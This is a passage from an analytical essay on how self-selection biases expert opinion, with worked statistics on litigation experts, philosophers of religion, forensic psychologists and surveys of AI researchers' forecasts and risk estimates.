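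Bennett also tested a way to identify people who know the limits of their knowledge. A later pair of experiments mixed 94 ordinary questions with six that had no correct answer, and let people decline to answer. Crowds of only those who declined all six were smaller than the full crowd but more accurate. How people handled the unanswerable questions predicted their value to the crowd better than their accuracy did.

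A survey of specialists could include a few impossible questions to identify respondents who answer even when they have no evidence. This would not catch everyone who joined the field out of conviction, because a person can readily admit ignorance about an obscure fact and still be far too sure of the claim their career depends on.

### When one side picks the expert

Each side in an American lawsuit can usually choose its own expert witnesses. In a 2014 article, Jonah Gelbach examined "expert mining", in which a litigant consults several experts and presents only the most favourable. If one expert in ten would support a claim, a litigant who consults ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one who does. Gelbach compared this to an expert who tests many soil samples and reports only the results that help the client. He considered making litigants disclose how many experts they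 had consulted, or excluding every opinion after the first.

Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, replied that neither remedy would work because a competent lawyer rarely needs a second expert. Lawyers can predict what an expert will say from previous cases, publications and reputation. Robertson cites a study of physicians who often testified about neurological birth injuries, in which only 21% split their cases almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. Each new expert also charges for hours of preparation. The lawyer therefore picks a reliable ally at the first attempt, and could truthfully tell the jury that no other expert was consulted.

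Hearing an expert from each side doesn't solve the problem, because the jury sees one expert for a claim and one against it even if 95% of the profession would reject it. Opposing advocates help a listener hear the best arguments, but they misrepresent how opinion is divided.

Robertson's alternative is a blinded-expert protocol, which he first proposed in 2010. It works as follows:

1. A litigant privately decides to use an intermediary and pays in advance for an opinion.
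2. The intermediary selects an expert without favouring either side, for example at random from a list of people already screened for competence.
3. The expert gives an opinion without knowing which side asked for it.
4. If the opinion is unfavourable, the litigant can keep it secret and either settle or hire an ordinary expert.
5. If the opinion is favourable and the litigant uses it at trial, the litigant must also disclose every other blinded opinion obtained on the same question.

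The third step, blinding, matters because even an expert chosen at random might slant an opinion to suit the client. Robertson cites research in which the same fingerprint examiner reached different conclusions about the same prints when given different background information. Blinding also prevents experts from turning down a case because they dislike the side asking.

The fifth step keeps the filter from returning even though litigants can hide an unfavourable opinion. Suppose a blinded expert would support 80% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones. A jury that hears one favourable opinion, and knows it was the only one obtained, can give it the full likelihood ratio of 4. An opinion from a hand-picked expert has a ratio close to 1, because the lawyer could have found someone to give it whether or not the claim was valid.

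Gelbach doubted that disclosure would always stop litigants from trying a second blinded expert. His objection depends on experts making one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose they support 60% of valid claims but only 5% of invalid ones. A favourable opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 12 and an unfavourable one 0.42, so the two together have a ratio of about 5. A litigant whose first expert said no could therefore still gain by asking another. But further attempts would soon stop helping, because three unfavourable opinions would cancel a favourable one.

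Robertson answered that juries almost never have such error rates available to them. Nobody has measured them for a physician judging whether a colleague met the standard of care, or for an accountant estimating damages. He also thought jurors would probably treat two conflicting opinions as cancelling each other out, so a litigant would do better to hide the first opinion and hire an ordinary expert. The two agreed that mining blinded experts would do little harm if it happened, because the jury would hear all of their opinions.

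Robertson seems right about how most trials work, and the experiments on neglect support his doubts about jurors' arithmetic. They also suggest a weakness in his scheme, because jurors who forget about the experts they never heard from may take a hand-picked expert at face value, which would leave litigants little reason to pay for a blinded one. However, Robertson reports that in tests he and David Yokum published in 2012, mock jurors found blinded experts more credible, and the litigants who used them got better results. That gives litigants a motive to use the protocol, but it improves verdicts only if blinded experts are also more likely to be right.

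The protocol removes the lawyer's influence on who testifies, but not the influence of prior belief on who enters the profession. In the earlier example of a field where believers were nine times as likely to join, a randomly chosen member's support for the central claim still has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. An intermediary who drew names from a list of homeopaths would nearly always find a believer in homeopathy. When the question is whether a whole field is right, the choice of list matters more than the random draw. A journalist or government would need to include qualified people from outside the field for the panel to be fair.

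### From short tasks to careers

Neglect of selection may well be worse outside the laboratory, where nobody describes the filter. In another condition, Barron and colleagues showed investors a selected record without telling them how the dice determined success, and these investors invested even more than those who knew. On the other hand, Enke's participants averaged less than a minute per task, whereas someone deciding how far to trust a profession can take days, look for people who left and ask for help with the statistics. Participants who took longer neglected the missing numbers slightly less, but this could be because more careful people both work slowly and make fewer mistakes.

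Specialists may be as prone to this neglect as their audience. In Enke's experiment, the computer showed people mostly numbers that agreed with their first guess. New recruits to a field are in a similar position, since most of the colleagues they meet were drawn in by the same belief. If they treat those colleagues as a random sample of informed people, they will become more confident than the evidence justifies. Seeing other people's estimates may not help them notice the error. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had received the same selected numbers, but they mostly kept their own.

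An experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, described by Barron and colleagues, comes closer to a choice of career. Participants decided whether to enter a competitive market, and too many entered. The excess was greater when people had volunteered for the experiment, which they presumably did because they thought they were good at the task. Camerer and Lovallo's explanation is that the volunteers didn't consider that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason, so people can apparently overlook selection even when they have just gone through it themselves.

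Bennett's findings are harder to extend to careers. The volunteers chose among dozens of questions in a few minutes and lost nothing by skipping one, and the experimenters knew every answer. A student choosing a profession makes one large decision, based on money and friends as well as knowledge and conviction. The experiments show that people can self-select by knowledge when the task encourages it, but they don't estimate w (the share of variation in belief that comes from signals) for any real field.

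Long careers also change people's opinions, and an hour-long task can't separate that change from selection. Nobody can randomly assign people to spend 20 years in a profession or out of it. Researchers can, however, ask students what they believe before they specialise and ask the same people again years later, including those who went into other work.

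## Surveys of specialists outside AI: philosophers of religion and forensic psychologists

Following students for decades is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly question people who are already in a field. One of the largest gaps they have found is between philosophers of religion and other philosophers. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers polled 931 philosophers for the PhilPapers Survey, which they published in 2014. According to De Cruz, 72.3% of the 47 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers.

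If nobody changed their mind, this gap would have to come entirely from who entered the field. The odds that a specialist was a theist were 0.723/0.277, or 2.61, and the odds for another philosopher were 0.116/0.884, or 0.13. Dividing the first by the second shows that theists would have to be about 20 times as likely as non-theists to take up philosophy of religion. This calculation treats the other philosophers as the pool that specialists came from. Adding the 47 specialists to that pool lowers the factor to 15, because they include about a quarter of the theists in the survey.

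Later surveys also found large gaps:

| Survey | Theists among specialists | Theists among other philosophers | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 20 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt (2016) | 73.1% | 23.9% | 9 |
| De Cruz (2017) | 60.5% | 15% | 9 |
| PhilPapers 2020 | 78% | 17% | 17 |

The 2020 row leaves out people who chose neither theism nor atheism. With them included, 69.5% of the specialists were theists. The lowest factor in the table, 9, is the filter strength assumed in the Bayesian example.

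### Expertise or selection?

Philosophers have debated the gap on their blogs since the first results came out. What's Wrong with the World (2009) gives two possible explanations: many people who believed in God for non-philosophical reasons had entered the field, or the people who understood the arguments best had found them convincing. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) expresses a strong suspicion that the first is right. Reflections on What Matters' *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* leans towards the second, on the grounds that a leading philosopher of language may never have studied the arguments for God's existence closely.

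The same essay rightly points out that the other philosophers are not an unfiltered comparison group. If students think of philosophy as hostile to religion, believers will tend to avoid the whole subject, and the 11.6% will be too low a figure for informed people in general. The essay has no data on how many believers this deters, but the factor of 20 could partly reflect believers staying out of the rest of philosophy.

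Other specialties give a rough idea of how far study and colleagues can move opinion when students arrive with few convictions. Hardly anyone starts university with a firm view on Newcomb's problem, which asks whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted the choice. In the 2020 survey, 23% of decision theorists would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers, a difference in odds of a factor of about 3. Philosophers of mind were only slightly more likely than others to think that the mind is physical (67% against 61%, a factor of 1.3). By far the largest gaps in the survey were in philosophy of religion, on theism (a factor of 17) and on whether design explains why the universe is suited to life (about 19), and many students have a view about God before they read any philosophy. This favours selection as the explanation for the larger gaps, although the arguments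 about God could simply be more persuasive than those about Newcomb's problem.

### What philosophers of religion say about themselves

De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and how their beliefs had changed. She advertised an anonymous questionnaire on a philosophy mailing list and two blogs, and analysed the answers of 139 respondents, all of whom were graduate students or had a doctorate. Of these, 85 were theists, 25 were atheists and 8 were agnostics. Most of the others held views that didn't fit these categories, such as belief in an indeterminate number of gods.

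Respondents could give several reasons for specialising in philosophy of religion. 43.9% cited religious upbringing or identity, and 33.1% cited philosophical interest. Only 7.2%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to spread or defend their views. De Cruz thinks upbringing and identity probably influenced more respondents than said so, because people don't notice everything that affects them and philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

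These answers show that religion draws people into the field, but not that belief always does. One professor, a committed Christian as a child, lost her faith during a first-year philosophy course and had been trying to understand what happened ever since. Her upbringing led her to the subject, but she entered it as a non-believer. De Cruz compares believers to people who play sport and so find the philosophy of sport relevant. Selection for interest in religion admits some former believers as well as current ones, so it biases a poll about God's existence less than selection for belief would.

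Of the 85 theists, 80 were Christian, four were Jewish and one was Muslim. The standard arguments for a creator or a necessary being would support Judaism and Islam about as well as Christianity, so expertise in those arguments doesn't explain the imbalance. Upbringing explains it easily, since about three quarters of the respondents worked in the United States or Britain. But someone in either country who became a theist because of the arguments would probably also join a church, so the imbalance is only modest evidence for selection.

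De Cruz is more concerned about the narrow range of backgrounds than about self-selection. She thinks joining a field because of one's upbringing is not in itself a reason to revise one's beliefs, a question philosophers debate under the heading of irrelevant influences. But she thinks philosophers of religion should be less confident because they have mostly compared Christianity or a general theism with scientific naturalism. She likens them to someone who carefully picks the best of three answers to a puzzle, then learns that missing pages listed 27 more.

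### Did study change their minds?

Of the 139 respondents, 17 had moved from religious belief to non-belief and 13 had moved the other way. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, Rasmussen points out that the field has many more theists than non-theists, so the raw counts aren't comparable. He divides the 17 by the 85 theists and the 13 by the 33 atheists and agnostics, which gives 20% and 39%. He concludes that philosophers of religion are nearly twice as likely to move towards theism as away from it.

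De Cruz had pointed out the opposite pattern. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 were former believers (36%, although she gives it as 33%), while only 11 of the 85 current theists (13%) were former non-believers. Her comparison shows where the current members of each group came from, while Rasmussen's is meant to show how likely a member of each group was to change.

For that purpose, Rasmussen should have divided by the number of people who started in each group. We can reconstruct those numbers if we assume that everyone whom De Cruz didn't count as a convert had stayed put:

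- Of the 85 current theists, 74 had always been believers. Adding the 17 who lost their belief gives 91 starting believers, of whom 19% changed.
- Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 21 had always been non-believers. Adding the 13 who gained belief gives 34 starting non-believers, of whom 38% changed.

The correction therefore makes almost no difference, and non-believers still changed at about twice the rate of believers. If those rates applied again and again, the share of theists would settle where the number of people losing belief equalled the number gaining it:

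share of theists = 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.19), or about two thirds.

This is the best case for the expertise reading. A field with these rates would end up about two-thirds theist whatever its members believed at the start, which is close to what the surveys found.

But the field would take a long time to get there, because the rates describe changes over a respondent's whole life so far, not over a year. A group that started with 11.6% theists, like the other philosophers in 2009, would have 43% after one round of changes at these rates and 57% after two, by which time most of its original members would have retired. For one round to end at 72.3%, the group would have to start with 79% theists. Theists would then have to be 29 times as likely to enter as non-theists, compared with 20 times if nobody changed their mind. With the figures from De Cruz's 2017 survey, the same calculation lowers the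 factor from 9 to 6. In both cases, theists would still have to be much more likely than non-theists to enter the field.

Even that calculation favours the expertise reading, because it assumes that everyone changed their mind after specialising. De Cruz reports that those who lost their faith often did so as undergraduates. One respondent began to doubt while reading Hume in his second year, then became curious about how he had ever been such an ardent believer. He was already moving towards atheism when he chose the field, so his change of mind affected who entered it. Others changed later, such as an assistant professor who began studying philosophy of religion as an atheist and came to lean towards belief after working through many arguments. De Cruz doesn't give separate counts for changes before and after specialising, so we can't calculate either rate for specialists alone.

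The survey also missed everyone who had left the field. A theist who loses faith may lose interest in the subject too, and 30% of respondents worked at faith-based institutions, some of which might be uncomfortable for a new atheist. If half of the believers who lost their faith had left the field, the true deconversion rate would be 34 out of 108, or 31%, and the long-run share of theists would fall from 67% to 55%. If half of the lifelong non-believers had also left, only 24% of non-believers would have converted, and the long-run share of theists would be 43%.

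The counts are also small. Given sampling error alone, the ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.7, which puts the long-run share of theists between 53% and 79%. That range doesn't account for the respondents being volunteers, or for the roughly one in four whose changes of belief fitted none of De Cruz's categories.

The rates also don't show that arguments caused the changes. Non-believers in this field work mostly among theists, and drifting towards their colleagues' opinion would produce the same pattern. Non-believers who choose to study religion may also be more open to it than philosophers of language who never considered the field. Their 38% rate is therefore probably too high for a typical non-believing philosopher who was made to study the same arguments.

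Among philosophers, belief in God is very stable in mid-career. Of those who took the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, 10.1% were theists the first time and 10.7% the second. Some individual changes may have cancelled out, and few of these people specialized in religion. Still, it would be surprising if one specialty had converted enough of its members to raise theism from about 10% to 70%. Selection is probably the main cause of the gap, with study and colleagues moving some people toward theism and others away from it.

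That conclusion makes the specialists' headcount weaker evidence for God without making the outsiders' headcount any stronger. A useful test would be to survey students before and after a compulsory course in philosophy of religion, since belief and interest wouldn't affect who heard the arguments.

### Forensic psychologists and the death penalty

The surveys of philosophers provide little information about people who could have entered the field but chose not to. Researchers could question both groups when they studied forensic psychologists, who assess defendants for the courts. Tess Neal trained in an American state that often used the death penalty. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Tess Neal Examines the Nature—and Limits—of Expertise*, she recalls that respected colleagues took capital cases because they believed they could keep their opinions about the death penalty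 out of their work, and that she wondered if they were right.

Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, examined the earlier step of who takes these cases at all. She posted questionnaires to 962 psychologists and got 351 back. Her analysis covers the 206 who worked where the death penalty was in force and said whether they had evaluated, or would evaluate, a capital defendant for each of the prosecution, the defence and the court. They also completed a 15-item scale of support for the death penalty, scored from 1 to 9.

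| Would accept capital cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 140 (68%) | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 (20%) | 2.69 |
| The defence only, or the defence and the court | 18 (9%) | 2.04 |
| The court only | 6 (3%) | 3.24 |
| The prosecution only, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

Neal had expected supporters of the death penalty to prefer the prosecution and opponents to prefer the defence. Only the prediction about opponents was right. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence, perhaps because the sample contained no strong supporters (the highest score was 6.33). Psychologists who refused all capital cases, or rejected only the prosecution, opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than those who would work for any side, though many opponents were also willing to work for any side. Each extra point of support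 more than tripled the odds that a psychologist would work for any side rather than only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court.

The psychologists who remain after the refusals are slightly more favourable to the death penalty than the full group. The 164 who would take at least some capital cases averaged 3.19, compared with 3.08 for all 206. Before rounding, the shift is 0.10 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations. If attitude alone had decided which 80% took part, the truncated-normal formula gives a shift of 0.36 standard deviations. The correlation between attitude and willingness to take part is therefore a little over 0.2, not far from the 0.3 that the earlier statistical examples assumed for entry into a research field. This estimate is only a rough guide to other filters because it comes from a single choice within one profession.

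Self-selection also separates the two sides' experts only slightly. If lawyers hired at random from everyone willing to work for them, the prosecution's experts would average 3.33 and the defence's 3.18. But lawyers don't hire at random, and a defence lawyer who wants a committed opponent of the death penalty has 18 obvious candidates. Blinding experts to which side is hiring them would stop them from choosing sides, but the 42 who refuse every capital case would still be missing.

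Being hired by one side seems to matter more. Neal describes an experiment by Murrie and colleagues, who gave forensic experts the same offender's file and led them to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave risk scores up to 0.85 standard deviations higher. Risk scores and attitudes aren't directly comparable, but this is a large effect on experts' conclusions, which Neal's survey didn't measure. She suggests the two effects may reinforce each other.

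Her figures have other limits. Psychologists reported what they would do, not which cases they had turned down. The questions came in the same packet as the attitude scale, which may have led them to give answers that looked consistent or respectable. Nearly two thirds of those who received the questionnaire didn't return it.

Neal compares the refusals to the "death qualification" of American juries, in which courts exclude anyone whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from considering it. In both cases, the people who remain support the death penalty more than the group they came from. But forensic psychologists as a profession support it much less than other people do. They averaged 3.16, compared with 4.14 for people with postgraduate education in earlier studies that used the same scale. This gap of about one point is ten times the shift that the refusals caused, and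 in the opposite direction. A sample of psychologists who take capital cases would therefore slightly overstate support for the death penalty in their own profession, and greatly understate it among highly educated people in general.

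## Surveys of AI researchers

People go into AI research partly because of what they expect AI to do, and researchers whose forecasts become public have usually volunteered them. Either choice could bias the forecasts. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, looked for signs of this bias in 2015 and has since run some of the largest surveys of the field.

### The 18-year gap

MIRI had collected decades of public predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, read each one as naming a year by which human-level AI was more likely than not. A colleague sorted the predictors into four groups, mostly from his own knowledge of the field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives each group's median for predictions made since 2000, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives the number of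 predictions:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did, and 11 of their 13 predictions (about 85%) named an earlier year than the other group's median. If working on AGI changed nobody's forecast, people with forecasts earlier than that median must have been about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as likely to go into AGI research as people with later ones. With only 13 predictions, however, sampling error alone would allow a factor anywhere from about 1.2 to 50. The predictions were also made over a period of at least 12 years, so part of the gap may reflect when people made them.

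Grace offered three explanations:

- **Selection:** AI researchers who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it.
- **Expertise:** AGI researchers are close enough to the work to see that it will succeed soon, and the news has not yet reached everyone else.
- **Planning fallacy:** AGI researchers, like most people, underestimate how long their own project will take.

Only expertise would be a reason to trust AGI researchers more than other AI researchers. The other two would be reasons to adjust their forecasts.

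Grace then considered how each explanation would affect a graph showing what share of a group expects human-level AI by each year. The planning fallacy might shorten every waiting time by the same proportion, so the AGI researchers' curve would look like the other AI researchers' curve squeezed towards the present. Selection would make it look like the early part of the other curve, because people with late forecasts stayed out of AGI research. Expertise might remove dates that well-informed people know to be wrong, or narrow the range of forecasts.

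The data couldn't separate these explanations because all three lead to similar curves. AI Impacts found that the gap between the two groups grew from about five years for their earliest forecasts to at least 60 for their latest. A planning fallacy that halved every waiting time would produce this pattern, turning 10 years into 5 and 120 into 60. Selection would also produce it if people who expected to wait a century never joined the field, as would expertise if AGI researchers knew enough to rule out such a long wait. Thirteen predictions are too few to show the finer differences between the curves. Grace concluded that the curves settled little, but she found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect.

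### Using the gap to limit the correction

AI Impacts proposed limiting the size of the correction by using the gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and those of other AI researchers. Selection, wishful thinking and the planning fallacy all make AGI researchers' forecasts earlier, so selection alone probably accounts for no more than the whole gap. The loss of optimists to AGI research also widens the gap by making the other researchers' forecasts slightly too late. Their group is much larger, however, so its average hardly changes, and most of the bias must be in AGI researchers' forecasts.

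Suppose AGI researchers make up 5% of all AI researchers. If their average forecast is the year A and everyone else's is A + 18, the average for the whole field is

0.05 × A + 0.95 × (A + 18) = A + 17.1.

If selection explains the entire gap, AGI researchers' forecasts are 17.1 years too early compared with the field they came from, and everyone else's are 0.9 years too late. If it explains only part of the gap, both errors are smaller. Correcting AGI researchers' forecasts for selection therefore adds at most about 17 years. For a group that makes up a share s of the field, the largest possible correction is (1 − s) times the gap, so with the same gap, two groups of equal size would each be off by at most nine years. This arithmetic is exact for means but approximate for the medians that AI Impacts reported.

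A collection of predictions can also be too early on average because it includes too many AGI researchers. They made 13 of the 29 predictions by AI researchers, or 45%. With the same 18-year gap between the two groups, a simple average of all 29 would be about eight years earlier than the other AI researchers' average, while the whole field's average would be only 0.9 years earlier. Weighting each group by its true size would remove this error of about seven years.

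AI Impacts thought that aggregated predictions were too early by "roughly decades". That larger figure relies on a further 50-year gap between AI researchers and the "others", a group of only six. AI Impacts also noted that computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar forecasts in a separate survey.

The 17-year limit fails if specialists learned something that made their forecasts later. Suppose AGI recruits start with forecasts 25 years earlier than those of other AI researchers, then discover real obstacles that add seven years. The gap is now 18 years, but the correction for selection should still be 25, because an unselected person who learned of the same obstacles would also add seven years. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could move forecasts in either direction. If AGI researchers gave earlier forecasts only because they had seen real signs of progress, the right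 correction is zero. Only the forecasts' later track record can show whether adding years would have made them more accurate.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns, citing AI Impacts, that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### The survey of 2,778 authors

Surveying a defined population avoids relying on people who volunteer predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. Replies came from 2,778 of 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

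The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, like human extinction, and 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

The wording of the questions strongly affected the timeline estimates. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put that point 17 years away. Others gave the chance for fixed years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The 17-year difference from wording alone was nearly as large as the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in 2015.

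Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who answered. They offered each participant $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series and included some of the researchers' names and affiliations. Those surveys had attracted a lot of publicity for their questions about extinction, so some recipients could guess that this one would ask about it too.

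### What the participation checks can reveal

The researchers looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

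Most of these differences had little connection with respondents' forecasts. For example, the median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. The clearest exception was respondents who took their first degree in Asia, who expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than the others. They made up about 39% of those whose region was known. If people with Asian degrees were also 84% as likely to respond, their true share would be about 46%, and correcting for this would move the average forecast earlier by less than a year.

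This check can reveal bias from underrepresenting a country, sex or type of employer, but not whether a worried academic in Germany was more likely to answer than an unworried one with the same number of citations. Weighting has the same limitation, as Horowitz and Manski showed.

A second check comes closer to measuring opinion. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues argue that this seems to rule out a sample dominated by people for whom AI's future is an ideological issue. If all of that 10.3% were among the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the 38% to 31%. This group therefore can't account for most of the worry. But people who are worried by temperament may have thought very little about AI, and this check would miss them.

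People could also leave after seeing the questions, and another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing. Including them would put the 38% figure between 32% (if none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance) and 47% (if all of them would have). People who started the survey rarely skipped questions, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Any large bias must therefore come from the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

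A pilot study shows how researchers could test whether opinion influences who answers a survey. Before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to about 1,000 others. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. Had they kept the groups separate, they could have used payment the way Heckman's method uses a change in funding, because payment affects who answers without affecting what they believe. If opinion had influenced who answered, the two groups' answers should have differed. But with about 150 replies from each group, only a difference of about 11 percentage points or more would have been distinguishable from chance, so a future survey would need larger groups.

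None of these checks tests for bias in who becomes an AI researcher. If enthusiasm about AI draws people into the field, the bias would remain even if every researcher responded.

### Critics who declined, regretted or ignored it

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quotes several researchers who were unhappy with the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't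 do extra work for strangers.

Only Dietterich's case directly suggests that researchers' opinions affected whether they responded. If many sceptics refused for his reason, the results would overstate concern. Van Erven's answers are in the data, and his complaint is about what the questions measure. Mitchell's reason has no obvious connection with her views on extinction, though she suspected that it would skew the sample towards junior people and those keen to be heard.

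In the survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations. Having too few eminent researchers in the sample therefore probably made little difference, unless those who responded were unusual among their peers. Time in the field mattered slightly more, since the figure was 48.0% among respondents with at least 20 years in it.

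Mitchell also objected that the researchers hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate couldn't fix this, because the objection is to the choice of target population. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else.

### If worried researchers answer three times as often

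A commenter called lilly raised similar doubts on a forum where Grace (2024) summarised the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Someone replied by asking how large this effect could be, supposing that researchers worried about risk were three times as likely to respond as those who weren't.

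Suppose 40% of respondents give extinction, or something equally bad, at least a 10% chance. The odds that a respondent holds this view are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives 0.22, so the share among all the researchers invited would be about 18%.

However, this assumption requires worried researchers to have answered about three times as often as unworried ones. With an overall response rate of 15%, the worried respondents are 6% of everyone invited and the unworried respondents are 9%. If the worried are only 18% of everyone invited, a third of them must have answered, compared with 11% of the unworried. The correlation between worrying and answering in Meng's identity would then be 0.24, almost five times the 0.05 assumed earlier.

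The commenter who proposed the example found a threefold effect implausible, because the invitation mentioned only AI progress and the largest differences between demographic groups were around 1.5-fold. A 1.5-fold effect in either direction gives the range of 31% to 50% calculated earlier. That seems more reasonable, although demographic differences are an uncertain guide to differences in opinion. lilly's evidence that many researchers are unconcerned came from conversations with two friends who are computer science professors, which is also a filtered sample.

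Surveys by other teams offer a partial check, since different teams' names and invitations would attract and repel different people. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of conference authors in which 524 of 2,652 people took part and participants' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% of 327 participants agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. These results make it unlikely that AI Impacts' reputation alone produced the worry in its survey. However, all the surveys were voluntary, so they could share a bias.

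Comparisons over time need only the weaker assumption that selection affected each survey equally, in which case it largely cancels out of the change. In 2022, Grace and colleagues asked authors from two of the six venues nearly the same questions, and 17% responded. That survey put a 50% chance of human-level machines at 2060, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey. The added venues don't seem to explain the change, because in 2023 authors from the original two gave almost the same date as the rest. But ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk appeared between the surveys, and these could have changed who wanted to answer as well as what people thought. AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 mentions a further survey in 2024, with results still to come.

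### Does familiarity cause concern?

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues say of a related result that thinking presumably improves predictions, but people may think a lot about a subject because it already worries them.

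In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined the same relationship in more detail. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom he reached through a fellowship programme he belonged to.

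Participants rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other participants.

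Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the same numbers would appear if worried people sought out the research. Including safety researchers in the sample could by itself produce much of the pattern. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. Given the spread of answers, this implies a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If the correlation between being a safety researcher and knowing the term were 0.5, the two correlations together would create one of about −0.2 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated, even if familiarity made no difference within any profession.

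Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

This is a small version of the test proposed earlier, in which outsiders see the specialists' evidence. The result counts against the idea that a few pages of argument are enough to make sceptics worry. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also can't show what several years of study would do. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

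### A survey that asked for the main worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers from a large online archive and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The team presents this result as a correction to the attention that existential risk receives in media and policy.

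The result is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a person who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The difference between 3% here and 38% in the earlier survey therefore isn't evidence of selection in either survey. The finding that few researchers put existential risk first is fairly robust, despite the very low response rate. If those researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, or only a third as likely, the true figure would still be between about 1% and 10%.

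Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% vs. 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% vs. 10%). O'Donovan and colleagues note that their statistical test shows a difference in proportions but doesn't establish causality. Expecting AGI could make people worry about it, but reading about the danger could also persuade them that AGI is coming. Choosing a particular branch of AI could lead to both beliefs or result from them. Because respondents took the survey only once, it can't show which came first.

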